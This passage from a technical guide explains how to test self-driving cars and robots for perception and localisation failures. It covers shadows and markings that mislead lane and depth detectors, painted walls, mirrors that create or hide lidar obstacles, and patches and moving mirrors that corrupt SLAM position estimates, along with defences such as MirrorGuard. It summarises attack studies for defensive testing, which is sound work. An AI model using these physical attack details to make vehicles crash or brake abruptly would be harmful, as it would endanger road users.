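The researchers attribute the effect to software that removes shadows before it looks for lines and leaves the bright strip behind. A simpler explanation may be enough, since a long, narrow, bright strip on dark ground has most of the features that a detector learns to associate with paint. In either case, a slatted fence or a bridge railing could presumably produce the same strips by accident, and they would appear and disappear as the sun moves. In the researchers' example of a winter morning at 34 degrees north, a shadow shrinks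 from 90 metres to 45 between eight and nine o'clock, so a road that passes a test at noon may fail the next morning.

### How much of this applies to current cars

None of the four studies tested a system released in 2025 or 2026. The Tesla ran 2018 software, the main OpenPilot tests used a release that is now almost seven years old, the 2021 comparison used research models rather than products, and the shadow study used detectors from 2022 and 2023. The success rates therefore describe older systems, and it is not known whether a current Tesla or OpenPilot would follow the same marks.

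Some of the findings should stay valid longer than the percentages. Steering speed is limited for mechanical and safety reasons, so any car with a similar limit will have to misread many frames before it leaves its lane. A warning that uses the same lane detector as the steering will still fail when the steering does. But a system that goes from image to path without fitting lane lines gives an attacker a different target, so its makers have to repeat the test to find out whether the old results still apply.

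### A test procedure

The replay method is the cheapest way to start. It uses one clean recording of each road, into which testers digitally insert the test surface. They can then try the surfaces that cause trouble at full size on a closed track, with nothing solid beside the lane. Each surface also needs a control run on the unaltered road, because some detectors misread the lane even there.

| Surface | What to vary | Control run |
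|---|---|---|
| Road repair | Length, brightness, stains, whether it crosses a lane line | The same road without the repair |
| Tar seam | Width, angle to the lane, wet or dry | The same road without the seam |
| Old line | Remaining contrast, angle to the current line | The road after complete removal |
| Shadow | Length, width and angle of bright strips, height of the sun | The same road under cloud |
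| Glare | Direction and height of the sun, wet surface, headlights | The same road with the light behind the car |

The car should approach each surface from several positions across the lane. Sato and colleagues used nine, from almost touching one line to almost touching the other. The test should also include junctions and other places where the painted lines stop, since that is where the Tesla swerved. Speed should vary too, because in the formula above, doubling the speed makes the car drift four times as far in the same time.

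For every frame, the log should record the cropped camera image, the detected points with their uncertainties, the fitted curves, the desired path, and both the requested and the actual steering angle. It should also record the car's true position, measured by an instrument that does not depend on the lane detector. Without the intermediate values, a tester can see that the car left its lane but not which step failed.

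Failure appears in the lane curve well before it appears in the steering. The desired path can bend fully within a single frame, but a wheel that turns at 25 degrees per second needs almost a second to reach the 24 degrees that the printed patch produced. After 0.3 seconds at 45 mph, the car has moved only about 2 centimetres sideways, which looks like normal wandering. The tester should therefore compare the desired path with the surveyed lane centre in every frame and record when they first diverge.

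The same model can be used to calculate how quickly a defence has to respond. Suppose that the software recognises the false curve after T seconds, then steers back and straightens up as fast as the limit allows. By the time the car is parallel to its lane again, it has moved twelve times as far sideways as it had at the moment of recognition. The car stays inside the 0.285-metre margin of a narrow local road at 45 mph only if T is no more than about 0.32 seconds. For the 0.735-metre highway margin at 65 mph, the maximum is about 0.34 seconds. Both times allow six camera frames. The model leaves out tyre slip and steering delays, so testers should recalculate the maximum T with measurements from their own vehicle.

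If the lane detector's curve bends but the car happens to stay in its lane, the run should still count as a detector failure, because a slightly longer repair or a higher speed could have carried the car over the line.

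## Testing whether the machine judges distance and obstacles correctly

A car that follows its lane perfectly can still hit an obstacle because it overestimates the distance, or brake for one that isn't there. Cameras and lidar both make these mistakes, but on different surfaces. A picture of a road can fool a camera without affecting lidar, while a mirror can make lidar detect a car in an empty lane.

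### How one camera estimates distance

A single image records the direction of everything in view but not its distance, because a small object nearby can cover the same pixels as a large one far away. Monocular depth estimation, which infers distance from one camera image, therefore has to rely on regularities in the scene. On a flat road, a level camera at height H sees a point on the ground at distance d at

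$$y = \frac{fH}{d}$$

pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. The lower a point on the road appears in the image, the closer it is. Size is another cue. An object of height S covers fS/d pixels, so if two cars are the same size and one looks half as tall, it is twice as far away. Nobody programs these formulas into a depth network, but it learns patterns from driving images that have much the same effect.

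A picture of a road can satisfy both cues. Suppose f is 1,000 and the camera is 1.5 m above the road. A point on the road 30 m ahead then appears 50 pixels below the horizon. If a wall 15 m ahead has a road painted on it, the same point in the painting can also appear 50 pixels below the horizon. In that frame, the formula gives 30 m for a surface only 15 m away.

The car's movement can reveal the trick. After the car drives 5 m, the real point would be 25 m away and 60 pixels below the horizon. The painted point would be 75 pixels below it, because the wall grows in the image as the car approaches. A network that compares frames could use this difference if it was trained to. A network that treats each frame separately would place the painted point 20 m away. The picture also looks right from only one camera height, because from a higher camera the painted horizon appears below the real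 one.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTube presenter and former NASA engineer Mark Rober put up a wall painted to look like the road, sky and surroundings. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) reports that a Tesla drove through the wall without braking, while a Lexus test vehicle from the lidar maker Luminar stopped in front of it. Both cars had stopped for a simulated child earlier in the video, so the Tesla could brake for an obstacle that looked like an obstacle. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* explains that lidar can detect an object even if it looks like more road, so the Lexus had the easier task.

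In an update, George cites critics' objections, reported by The Verge, that Autopilot seemed to be off during parts of the test, that Rober used several takes and that Luminar promoted the video. PetaPixel adds that Rober used an older version of Autopilot. He did not test Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software.

Rober answered the first objection by posting raw footage. According to NDTV, he did not know why Autopilot switched off 17 frames before impact, since his feet were not on the pedals. At 30 frames per second, that is 0.57 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph covers about 10 m. Stopping from that speed takes about 20 m under hard braking. If those figures are roughly right, Autopilot was on when it should have started to brake. ZME Science mentions 16 earlier cases in which Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact, so a late switch-off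 is not by itself evidence of fakery. The objection that Rober tested old software in a single staged scene is stronger.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test on a closed course with FSD switched on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that a Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD 12.5.4.2 did not stop for the wall in any run, so Paul had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD 13 showed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself in every run. Futurism reports that the Model Y registered the wall only when it was almost touching it.

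These repeats show that a camera-only car can detect at least one painted wall, but they don't establish why the Cybertruck succeeded. It had different cameras, a different computer and newer software, and its cameras presumably sit higher. MotorBiscuit reports that Paul tested the Cybertruck in the evening, so the light differed too. Low light could have made the wall stand out, for example if headlights lit it differently from an open road. To separate these explanations, a tester would run both cars at the same hour and change one factor at a time. Paul also didn't test with a mannequin or in rain, according to Carscoops.

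In July, after more than 1,000 miles of driving in fair weather, the vehicle-testing firm AMCI Testing (2026) found that a later version of Tesla's software, FSD 14.3.4, had "dramatically improved", though the firm had yet to test it in rain or fog. A month later, an owner reported that a Hardware 3 car on FSD v14.1 Lite had driven over a log at 32 mph without stopping (Lambert, 2026, *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*). One owner's report can't establish whether the software missed the log or judged it safe to cross. A pass on the newest hardware doesn't show that older cars would pass, so testers should record the hardware and software versions with every result.

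### Road markings that shift the distance of an object

Road markings are far more common in traffic than painted walls. *Beware of Road Markings*, a 2024 study by Liu, Wu and colleagues, found that markings can change a machine's estimate of the distance to whatever stands behind them. The researchers call their attack Adversarial Road Marking.

They began by measuring which parts of an image a depth network relies on. For a chosen object, they calculated how strongly its average estimated depth D responds to a small change in each pixel:

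$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c} \left|\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_c}\right|$$

Here xc is the pixel's value in one of the three colour channels. In all eight networks that Liu and colleagues examined, pixels on the road close to the object had a strong influence. They suggest that the networks use the road to judge perspective and the scale of anything on it, because its edges run towards the vanishing point and its width stays constant.

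The researchers then computed a patch as wide as the lane and about 4.5 m long, to lie on the road just in front of the object. The computation rewarded a larger estimated distance to the object, averaged over many images of cars, pedestrians and roadblocks, and penalised patterns that did not look like an ordinary marking. It also penalised any change in the estimated depth of the patch itself, so a check that only looks for bumps or holes in the road would probably miss the patch.

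The test used 100 street scenes and 60 object images that had played no part in computing the patches. Liu and colleagues measured the relative shift, which is the change in estimated distance divided by the original estimate. Its average over the eight networks was 1.507, so an object at 12 m would appear to be at about 30 m. The average hides a wide spread:

| Network | Relative shift | Where an object at 12 m would appear |
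|---|---|---|
| Least affected | 0.313 | 16 m |
| Midpoint of the eight | 1.02 | 24 m |
| Most affected | 4.488 | 66 m |

Even the smallest of these errors could cause a crash. Suppose that a car brakes at the last moment at which it could still stop, and that its estimate is too large by a factor k throughout the approach. It then has only 1/k of the distance it needs, and it hits the object at

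$$v_{\text{impact}} = v\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{k}}$$

where v is its original speed. At 50 km/h, the average factor of 2.5 leads to an impact at about 39 km/h. A factor of 1.14, which the researchers treated as the smallest useful effect, still leads to an impact at about 18 km/h. Real planners leave a margin, and testers can use this formula to check whether it is large enough.

The patches also affected kinds of object that the researchers had not used to compute them. On one network, patches computed with images of cars increased the estimated distance of cars by 244% and of pedestrians by 191%. An earlier method, which puts the patch on a single object, increased the estimated distance of a group of three pedestrians by only 14%, compared with 242% for the road patch. Random gaps in the pattern, like those that fallen leaves would cause, did not stop the patches from working.

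However, an attacker would need to know the exact network, because patches computed on one network barely changed the estimates of others (by between −7% and +1%). The lane patches of Sato and colleagues transferred much better, but they only had to work across versions of the same software.

The figures in metres also need caution because all eight networks output relative depth, so the 30 m figure is a conversion. In the main tests, the object was about 12 m away, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h under hard braking, excluding reaction time. A car should have begun to brake well before that point, so the larger distances matter more. The only physical test used one network, a printed road and a toy car at a scale of about 1:50, and gave an average shift of 1.088. No planner received any of these estimates, so the study does not show how a vehicle would respond.

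Ordinary markings should be tested the same way. A tester can place a soft dummy behind an arrow, a zebra crossing or a repair patch, and compare the car's estimates of the dummy's distance with those from a run on bare asphalt. The comparison should start far enough away for the car to stop comfortably, and continue to the end of the approach.

### What lidar measures on mirrors, water, glass and dark surfaces

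Most surfaces are rough enough to scatter a laser pulse in many directions, so some of the light returns to the sensor. Windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies can instead reflect it in a single direction, like a mirror. If the pulse then hits another object and comes back by way of the same mirror, lidar measures the length of the whole detour but plots the point straight ahead:

$$r = a + b$$

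In this formula, a is the distance from the sensor to the mirror and b is the distance from the mirror to the object. If the mirror is 10 m from the sensor and the object is 15 m from the mirror, the pulse travels 50 m there and back. The lidar halves this distance and plots a point 25 m along the original beam, 15 m behind the mirror. Many such points form a phantom, an obstacle the machine reports where there is none.

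The mirror weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. A mirror with reflectance ρ therefore returns ρ² of the power that would arrive over the same distance without it. For a good mirror with a reflectance of 0.9, this is 0.81, so the signal drops by only about a fifth.

By the same geometry, a bumper 0.6 m above a still puddle can produce points 0.6 m below the water's surface. Depending on how it is written, the software could treat these points as a hole or discard them as impossible. Neither these points nor a gap left by pulses that never return can show how deep the water is. Glass is less predictable because it lets some light through and reflects some. The lidar may record the room behind a window, a reflection of the street or nothing, and the result can change with the angle.

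Dark surfaces absorb most of the pulse. If a surface scatters light evenly and is wider than the beam, the returning power is proportional to its reflectance and falls with the square of the distance. The maximum range is therefore proportional to the square root of reflectance, so the sensor can detect a surface that reflects 80% of the light four times as far away as one that reflects 5%. A sensor's advertised range is of little use to a tester who doesn't know the reflectance of the manufacturer's target.

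A gap in the data can mean empty space, but it can also mean a puddle, a window or a black car. Software that treats every gap as free space will eventually drive into one of these hazards.

### Adding and removing obstacles with a mirror

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to make obstacles appear and disappear. They tested this on a Kia Soul with a roof-mounted lidar and Autoware, an open-source driving system.

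Yahia and colleagues hid a traffic cone 4 m in front of the stationary car by placing a 60 by 40 cm mirror between the two. They tested four mirror angles, twice each, for ten seconds at a time. The cone was missing from the lidar data at every angle, and Autoware's map of occupied space marked its position as free. An opaque board would also have hidden the cone, but the lidar would have detected the board. With the mirror, the lidar recorded points from the ground nearby, so the software had neither an obstacle nor a suspicious gap to react to. They did not let the car drive itself towards the hidden cone, so this result covers perception only.

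In the opposite attack, they placed mirror tiles costing about 60 dollars at the corner of a junction to reflect the approaching car back to its own lidar. With two tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, 74%. At 8 km/h, Autoware stopped for the phantom in every successful attack, but the paper does not give the number of failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The angle of the mirrors determined whether the car stopped well before the turn or braked abruptly in the middle of it.

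*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same recordings with a similar detector, which reported a car in only 13 of the 216 scans that contained a phantom. But Autoware stops for any obstacle in its path, whatever the label, and in the recordings with the largest mirror, a phantom overlapped the car's path in 41 of 85 scans. A test that counts only phantoms labelled as cars would miss most of those 41.

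A stop that looks cautious can cause a crash. In a simulator, the phantom made a car brake from 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. Yahia and colleagues report the same outcome for all three mirror arrangements they list.

Both mirror papers also describe an attack called Shadow Hack, in which the attacker lays mats on the ground that absorb laser light or reflect it away. The mats remove the points lidar would normally record there, and a detector then reports a car that isn't there. This probably works because a real car also blocks the ground behind it, so a detector can learn to associate missing ground with a vehicle. According to Yahia and colleagues, the attack's developers tested it in simulation and in a basic outdoor trial, but not on a complete self-driving system. Puddles and very dark asphalt also remove ground points, so they are worth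 testing for the same false alarm.

### MirrorGuard

A phantom consists of real pulses that the sensor itself sent out, so defences that look for foreign laser signals do not detect it. MirrorGuard, which Bouferroum and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for the effects of the detour. It first finds flat, upright surfaces that might be mirrors, and then applies three physical tests to the points behind them:

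1. The beam to the point must pass through the outline of the suspected mirror.
2. The point must lie behind the mirror's surface. In the earlier example, the beam meets the mirror at 10 m and the point is at 25 m. The mirror is opaque, so no direct pulse could have come from there.
3. The points must be darker than other surfaces at the same distance, since the mirror weakens the pulse twice.

The main checks need about four scans before they confirm a phantom. MirrorGuard then deletes its points before any detector receives them.

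The darkness test was more useful than the reflectance calculation suggests. Phantoms in the recordings were only 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright as their background, and the reflection of a white car was no brighter. A car that looks bright to a person can reflect little laser light. Because the phantoms were dim, a defence that looks for unusually bright points did worse than guessing on them.

Bouferroum and colleagues tested the filter on nine real recordings from the earlier mirror experiments. It removed 96.31% of the phantom's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed came from a reflection. It wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million other points. With the outline test alone, only 58.40% of the removed points came from a reflection, because real objects can also appear within the outline of a flat surface. Without the darkness test, the filter removed 89.2% of the phantom's points.

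A trained network did slightly better, finding 98.38% of phantom points, but it found only 50.0% when the mirror was tilted outside the range of angles the network was trained on. MirrorGuard doesn't use training examples, which is an advantage against an attacker who can choose the mirror's angle.

The driving results come only from simulation. Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without the filter and in none with it. In separate runs with a second car following, that car hit the first in all five attacks without the filter and in none of the five with it. In a control run with the mirror in place but its reflection switched off, Autoware did not stop, which rules out the mirror's physical presence as the cause.

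A tester should measure the filter's delay and errors. Points in the direction of a suspected mirror reach the driving software about 0.73 seconds after their scan, and a car at 20 km/h travels 4.1 m in that time. A real pedestrian in that direction would also be reported late. When a pedestrian stood next to the phantom, the filter removed up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's points. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in two of ten simulated drives, because the phantom was visible in only three scans.

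Bouferroum and colleagues left out attacks that hide objects, so MirrorGuard does not address the missing cone. They also excluded curved or moving mirrors, reflections off a second mirror-like surface, and weather effects. Moving mirrors can also shift a vehicle's estimate of its own position. The filter wrongly removed nothing from the car's path in two ordinary city recordings, but glass facades and wet roads still need a dedicated test. The nine attack recordings come from one sensor at one site, and three of the researchers also worked on the original attack. An independent team should repeat the test elsewhere before anyone relies on the percentages.

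### A test matrix

As in the lane tests, each surface needs a control run. Covering a mirror or window with a matt cloth is a good control, because it removes the reflection and leaves everything else in place. Testers should log the distance at which the machine first detects each obstacle, the error in the obstacle's position and how many scans each phantom lasts. They should test each sensor alone first, because a combined result can hide a fault in one sensor.

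The camera entries for the first two rows and the lidar entries for mirrors and mats follow the studies above. The other entries are predictions based on how each sensor works, and a test may prove them wrong.

| Surface | Single camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with a picture of a road | Open road; wall detected late or never | Wall at the correct distance | Wall at the correct distance, or a weak echo if it is foam |
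| Altered marking in front of an object | Object too far away or too near | Correct distance | Correct distance |
| Flat upright mirror | Reflected scene taken for a real one | Phantom behind the mirror; real object behind it missing | Phantom or missing echo, if the backing is metal |
| Still water | Reflections taken for objects; depth unknown | Gap, or points below road level | Little change; depth unknown |
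| Window or glass wall | Room behind it taken for free space | Points from behind the glass, a phantom or a gap | Weak echo, stronger from a metal frame |
| Matt black object | Poor outline at night or in shadow | Few points, and only at short range | Depends on material and shape, not colour |
| Reflective or absorbing mat | Flat patch, possibly taken for an obstacle | Missing ground points; possible phantom car | Little change from a flat mat; possible echo from a raised metal edge |

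## Testing whether the machine keeps track of its position

Cameras and lidar measure distance from the machine, so a delivery robot can measure its distance to a wall correctly and still be wrong about where it is on its map. Satellite signals can correct its position outdoors, but they don't reach far into tunnels, warehouses or underground car parks. An attacker can also fake them, as in the GPS study by Shen and colleagues. Without satellite signals, the machine has to estimate its position from its own movement and its surroundings.

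### How a small heading error grows

As well as distance, wheel odometry gives the heading, because a robot turns when the wheels on one side travel further than those on the other:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{d_R - d_L}{b}$$

Here d_R and d_L are the distances that the right and left wheels have rolled, b is the distance between the wheels, and the angle is in radians. If the wheels are 0.5 m apart and the right one slips by 1 cm, the estimated heading changes by 0.02 radians, or 1.1 degrees, even though the robot has not turned.

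A constant heading error θ shifts the position estimate sideways by d sin θ after a distance d. An error of one degree shifts it by about 1.7 m over 100 m. A car steering by this estimate would reach the limit of a highway lane's 0.735 m margin after 42 m.

The sideways error grows faster if the heading keeps drifting, for example because a gyroscope has a small constant error. Doubling the distance then quadruples the sideways error. A heading error that grows steadily by 1 degree every 100 m causes a sideways error of 0.9 m after 100 m and 3.5 m after 200 m.

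Accelerometers have a similar problem, because the software has to add up their readings twice to get a distance. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimate 0.5 m out after ten seconds and 18 m out after a minute. Inertial sensors are therefore useful for bridging short gaps but can't replace the other methods for long.

### Ground that defeats camera matching

Visual odometry estimates movement from camera images. The software picks out small distinctive points, called features, and finds them again in the next frame. Xu, Deng and colleagues describe the usual steps in *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*. The software predicts its new position by assuming constant speed and calculates where known points should appear in the new image. It then adjusts the position until the calculated and observed points line up as closely as possible.

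Bare ground has few features to match. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, ran one system on five indoor recordings. It lost track of its position in 14% of frames in the recording that mostly showed a floor, but in at most 0.2% of frames in each of the others. When the researchers digitally altered the images, the system lost track in about 76% of frames in one recording but in none in a recording of a desk with several objects. An attacker would need access to the camera's data to make these changes, but the comparison suggests a scene with many features gives some protection.

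Repeated patterns contain many features that look alike. If paving joints are 50 cm apart and a robot moves forward 45 cm between frames, the new image of the joints fits a backward movement of 5 cm just as well.

Moving landmarks cause a different error, because the software can mistake their movement for the vehicle's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, drove a car with five camera-based systems. One of the systems, ORB-SLAM3, had an average error of 3.26 m with fewer than five moving objects around and 13.20 m with more than ten. The average error of DynaSLAM, which tries to filter out moving objects, rose from 3.14 m to 7.28 m. In heavy rain, three of the five systems lost track of the car's position altogether.

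### Lidar in tunnels and on open ground

Lidar odometry shifts and rotates each new scan until its points lie as close as possible to the surfaces in the previous one. This is called scan matching, and the shift that fits best gives the machine's movement. To see when it fails, suppose that the software has found the correct alignment and then slides the scan a further distance s in direction u. The total squared error becomes

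$$E(s) = s^2 \sum_i (n_i \cdot u)^2$$

where nᵢ is an arrow of length one that points straight out of the surface at point i. In a smooth tunnel, all of these arrows point across the tunnel. If u points along it, every term is zero, and the scan fits equally well whether the machine has moved a metre or stayed still. The walls still fix the sideways position and the heading, as *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) explains. On flat open ground, *X-ICP* (2022) expects scan matching to leave three things undetermined: both horizontal directions and the rotation about a vertical axis.

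Engineers call a scene degenerate when it has too little detail to fix a robot's position in some direction. A few door frames can provide enough detail, so a robot may still keep track of its position in a tunnel that looks uniform to a person. It may also do well in a corridor until someone closes the doors.

### Closing a loop

In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), the machine builds a map while estimating its own position on it. When it recognises a place it has been before, it adjusts the map so that both visits appear at the same place. This step, called loop closing, can remove drift that has built up over a long route.

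Loop closing also depends on places looking different. Two identical warehouse aisles can produce a false match, which pulls distant parts of the map together and can shift the robot's position by the distance between the aisles. In long hallways, the system may find no match. *2DLIW-SLAM* (2024) imitated a long hallway by limiting a lidar's range to 3 m. Wheel odometry kept the short-term tracking steady, but loop closing had difficulty and left drift in the map.

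### A moving mirror beside the route

A still mirror creates a fixed imaginary room behind the glass. In principle, matching scans against a fixed room gives the right movement even if the room isn't real. A mirror that turns makes the imaginary room move. If it turns by an angle Δθ between scans, a phantom point at distance r moves by

$$L = 2r\sin(\Delta\theta)$$

If a mirror turns half a degree between scans, the reflection of an object 20 m from it moves by 0.35 m. Scan matching discards pairs of points that are too far apart, so a fast-turning mirror has little effect, but a slow one keeps the points close enough for the software to accept the pairs.

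Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDrift*, turned this into an attack on lidar SLAM. Their attacker knows the robot's route but nothing about its software, and places a mirror beside the path. The main error measure is the absolute pose error:

$$\text{APE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left\|\hat{p}_t - p_t\right\|^2}$$

p̂ₜ is the estimated position at time t, pₜ is the reference position and N is the number of positions compared. The researchers tested three open-source systems and ran each simulated condition 20 times. Errors in the table are in metres.

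| System | Sensors | No mirror, simulated | Mirror placed at random, simulated | Mirror placed by computer search, simulated | Mirror outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | Lidar | 0.06 | 0.43 | 3.31 | 6.03 |
| FAST-LIO2 | Lidar and inertial | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 3.46 |
| GLIM | Lidar and inertial | 0.21 | 0.55 | 2.90 | 4.77 |

The largest heading error in a simulated run averaged between 6.5 and 9.7 degrees, depending on the system. Phantom points caused nearly all the error. When the simulated mirror only blocked the view, the position error stayed below 0.24 m for every system. Placing the mirror carefully gave little advantage when it was more than 3 m from the route, so narrow paths deserve the most attention.

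The outdoor test used an electric wheelchair carrying a modern lidar that recognises its own pulses, a feature that does not protect against mirrors. Someone rocked a full-length mirror by hand because wind made the motorised version unstable. The paper gives one error figure for each system in this test, but none for the same systems outdoors without the mirror. The simulated results suggest that the error without the mirror would be small, but a repeat of the test should measure it.

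Nagata and colleagues compare their errors with the lane margins from the road-patch study. This overstates the danger somewhat, because the absolute pose error also includes error along the route. A car that is 3 m further ahead than it estimates may brake late for a junction, but it is still in its lane. Testers should report sideways error and error along the route separately.

### Patches against visual SLAM and odometry

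Chen and colleagues hid repeated black and white dots in ordinary-looking advertising posters. The dots stand out enough for the software to select them as features, but look so alike that it matches the wrong ones from frame to frame. When the posters were placed beside the route of a BMW fitted with a camera, ORB-SLAM3's error in sunshine rose from 2.59 m to 9.40 m.

In the rural test, the attack raised the error from 13.92 m to 25.40 m. No route in these tests was longer than 80 m, so a system that is almost 14 m out without an attack already can't guide a car. Testers should also include an ordinary poster of the same size as a control, because any dense texture might draw features away from the rest of the scene.

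On a small robot in a corridor, the error rose from 1.52 m to 7.02 m. In a separate trial, the robot used ORB-SLAM3 to navigate a corridor 2 m wide. After it passed a patch on a bin, its map showed a bend in the straight corridor, and it began to turn towards the wall. Chen and colleagues infer a collision from the point where the SLAM track crosses the wall. The trial is evidence that a patch can affect steering, but they don't report how many runs they made.

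Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, attacked a trained network that estimates movement from pairs of images. In simulation, they put a 30 m square patch on the side of a building. On routes not used to compute the patch, the position error after 10 m of flight was 61% of the distance travelled, compared with about 26% without the patch. Random patterns and a scrambled version of the patch slightly reduced the error, so the attack depended on the specific pattern they had computed. With a patch 18.75 m across, the error was only 31%.

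The effect almost vanished in a closed-loop test, where the simulated drone steered by its own estimates. After 45 m, the error was 71% with the patch and about 63% without it. The drone was already so far off course without the patch that the patch could add little error. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a drone that navigates well to learn how much the patch affects such a drone.

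Patches can also cause false loop closures. In a 2022 study cited by Nemcovsky and colleagues, Ikram and colleagues did this with a simple, highly textured patch at chosen places. Xu and colleagues added patches and altered objects at two places in public driving recordings. The software then closed a false loop at a junction and moved the vehicle's estimated position to the other place. The researchers call such conspicuous patches impractical in the real world.

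Other attacks use moving images, much as MirrorDrift uses a moving mirror. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori misled visual odometry in simulation with a patch whose content slides in one direction. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues projected video to mislead drones that use ORB-SLAM3.

### Comparing independent sources

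The most direct check compares two estimates of the same movement. *DARE-SLAM* (2021) compared the forward movement estimated from lidar with that from wheels and inertial sensors, at one-second intervals in a featureless corridor, and called the difference "lidar slip". A simpler version works when the vehicle has stopped. If the estimated position moves while the wheels are still, something is wrong. This check is useful at traffic lights because a long stop, as Xu and colleagues point out, gives an attacker hundreds of frames in which to build up an error.

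The comparison works only if at least one source is reliable on the test terrain. The entries below follow from how each method works.

| Terrain | Source likely to fail | Source to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | Camera matching | Wheels, or lidar if walls are in range |
| Identical aisles or tiles | Camera matching, loop closing | Wheels and gyroscope |
| Smooth tunnel | Lidar, along the tunnel | Wheels |
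| Flat open ground | Lidar position and heading | Wheels and gyroscope |
| Crowds and moving vehicles | Camera and lidar matching | Wheels and gyroscope |
| Ice or loose gravel | Wheels | Camera or lidar matching |

A disagreement between two position estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. In an icy tunnel, the wheel and lidar estimates of distance travelled can both be wrong. Slow errors can also stay below the alarm threshold. If the software tolerates a difference of 10 cm per second, the position can drift by 6 m in a minute without an alarm, so the software should also compare the total distances over longer periods.

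The check also needs the two estimates to be separate, as they are before the software combines them, because combining sources can average a wrong measurement into the result. FAST-LIO2 and GLIM already combine lidar with inertial data, and the mirror still caused errors of metres in their position estimates. Nagata and colleagues suggest adding wheel odometry or satellite positioning as a countermeasure, but they didn't test either.

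### Scan-match quality

After matching two scans, the software can calculate the average distance left between paired points and the share of points that were paired. A poor fit may mean that the scene has changed or that the alignment is wrong. It may also mean only that the robot is passing a hedge that is moving in the wind.

A good fit doesn't prove that the estimated position is correct. In a smooth tunnel, the fit is excellent at every position along the axis, and a false loop closure between two identical aisles also fits well. Phantom points from a slowly moving mirror count as matched too. If the software averages only the accepted pairs, it leaves out the points that fit worst, so testers should also log the share of rejected points. MirrorDrift doesn't report whether the average fit or the share of rejected points would have raised an alarm.

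### Directions the geometry leaves open

Software can detect a tunnel from the sum in the scan-matching formula. If 1,000 points face across the tunnel and 20 points on door frames face along it, the sum is 1,000 for sideways movement and 20 for forward movement. A full check uses a matrix called the Hessian to cover all three directions of movement and all three rotations at once. Very small values mark the directions in which the scan can't determine the machine's position or rotation.

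The software can then use another source for only those directions. *LiLi* (2026) did this with a wheeled robot in a curved 260 m tunnel, taking the missing movement from wheel odometry. A standard lidar-inertial system that didn't do this failed as soon as it entered the tunnel.

It is hard to decide how small is too small. *Learning-based Localizability Estimation for Robust LiDAR Localization* (2022) notes that most checks use a hand-set threshold, and that the right value varies between environments and sensors. When DARE-SLAM tested its measure on 254 hand-labelled scans, the measure ranked a degenerate scan above a normal one 88.7% of the time. In the X-ICP experiments, an earlier check overestimated how well rotation was constrained, which led to a broken map. A Hessian-based check also failed at the cluttered entrance of the LiLi tunnel.

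This check measures whether the scan contains enough geometry to determine the machine's position, not whether that geometry is real. A mirror adds false surfaces to the scan, so it can make the position look better determined. Identical aisles also pass, because each has plenty of corners and shelf ends.

### Running the test

The test needs a reference position from an instrument that shares no sensor with the machine. Driving back to the start and measuring the gap is easier but can miss large errors. If the software uses a wheel circumference that is 1% too large and the robot drives 100 m out and then back, its position estimate is 1 m out at the far end but correct again on its return. Loop closing can also hide errors, because it corrects the map after the robot has driven on the wrong estimate. Testers should save each estimate as it was when the robot used it, then replay the recording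 with loop closing switched off.

A single pass or fail also shows little about how much harder the conditions could get before the machine fails. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test framework for visual SLAM, searches for the severity of rain, fog, low light or lens damage at which a system fails. Testers can do the same with terrain by covering more and more of a patterned floor with plain sheeting, or closing a corridor's doors one at a time, until the position error exceeds the limit. For each run, they should record whether an alarm came before that point and, if so, how far the machine travelled between the alarm and the failure.

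## Testing footing on loose, slippery and deceptive ground

A robot can have a perfectly accurate position estimate and still sink into the ground. Cars on paved roads rarely have this problem, but off-road vehicles, legged robots and household robots have to judge a surface's traversability before they put their weight on it. Traversability is how safely and easily a given machine can cross a given piece of ground, so a gravel slope may be easy for a tracked vehicle and impossible for a robot with small wheels.

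### How a machine rates the ground ahead

The oldest method uses the shape of the ground. *A Survey of Traversability Estimation for Mobile Robots* (Sevastopoulos and Konstantopoulos, 2022) describes the usual map as a grid in which each cell holds a height and its uncertainty. Software can calculate slope, roughness and step height from neighbouring cells, then compare them with what the machine can climb.

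A team led from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also placed a virtual robot on the measured ground. In *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (2020), Thakker, Alatur and colleagues fitted a plane to the ground points under the robot's footprint to estimate its tilt. Their software rejected a position if the tilt was too steep, if too many points would touch the robot's body, or if there were too few ground points around a gap, which could mean a hole.

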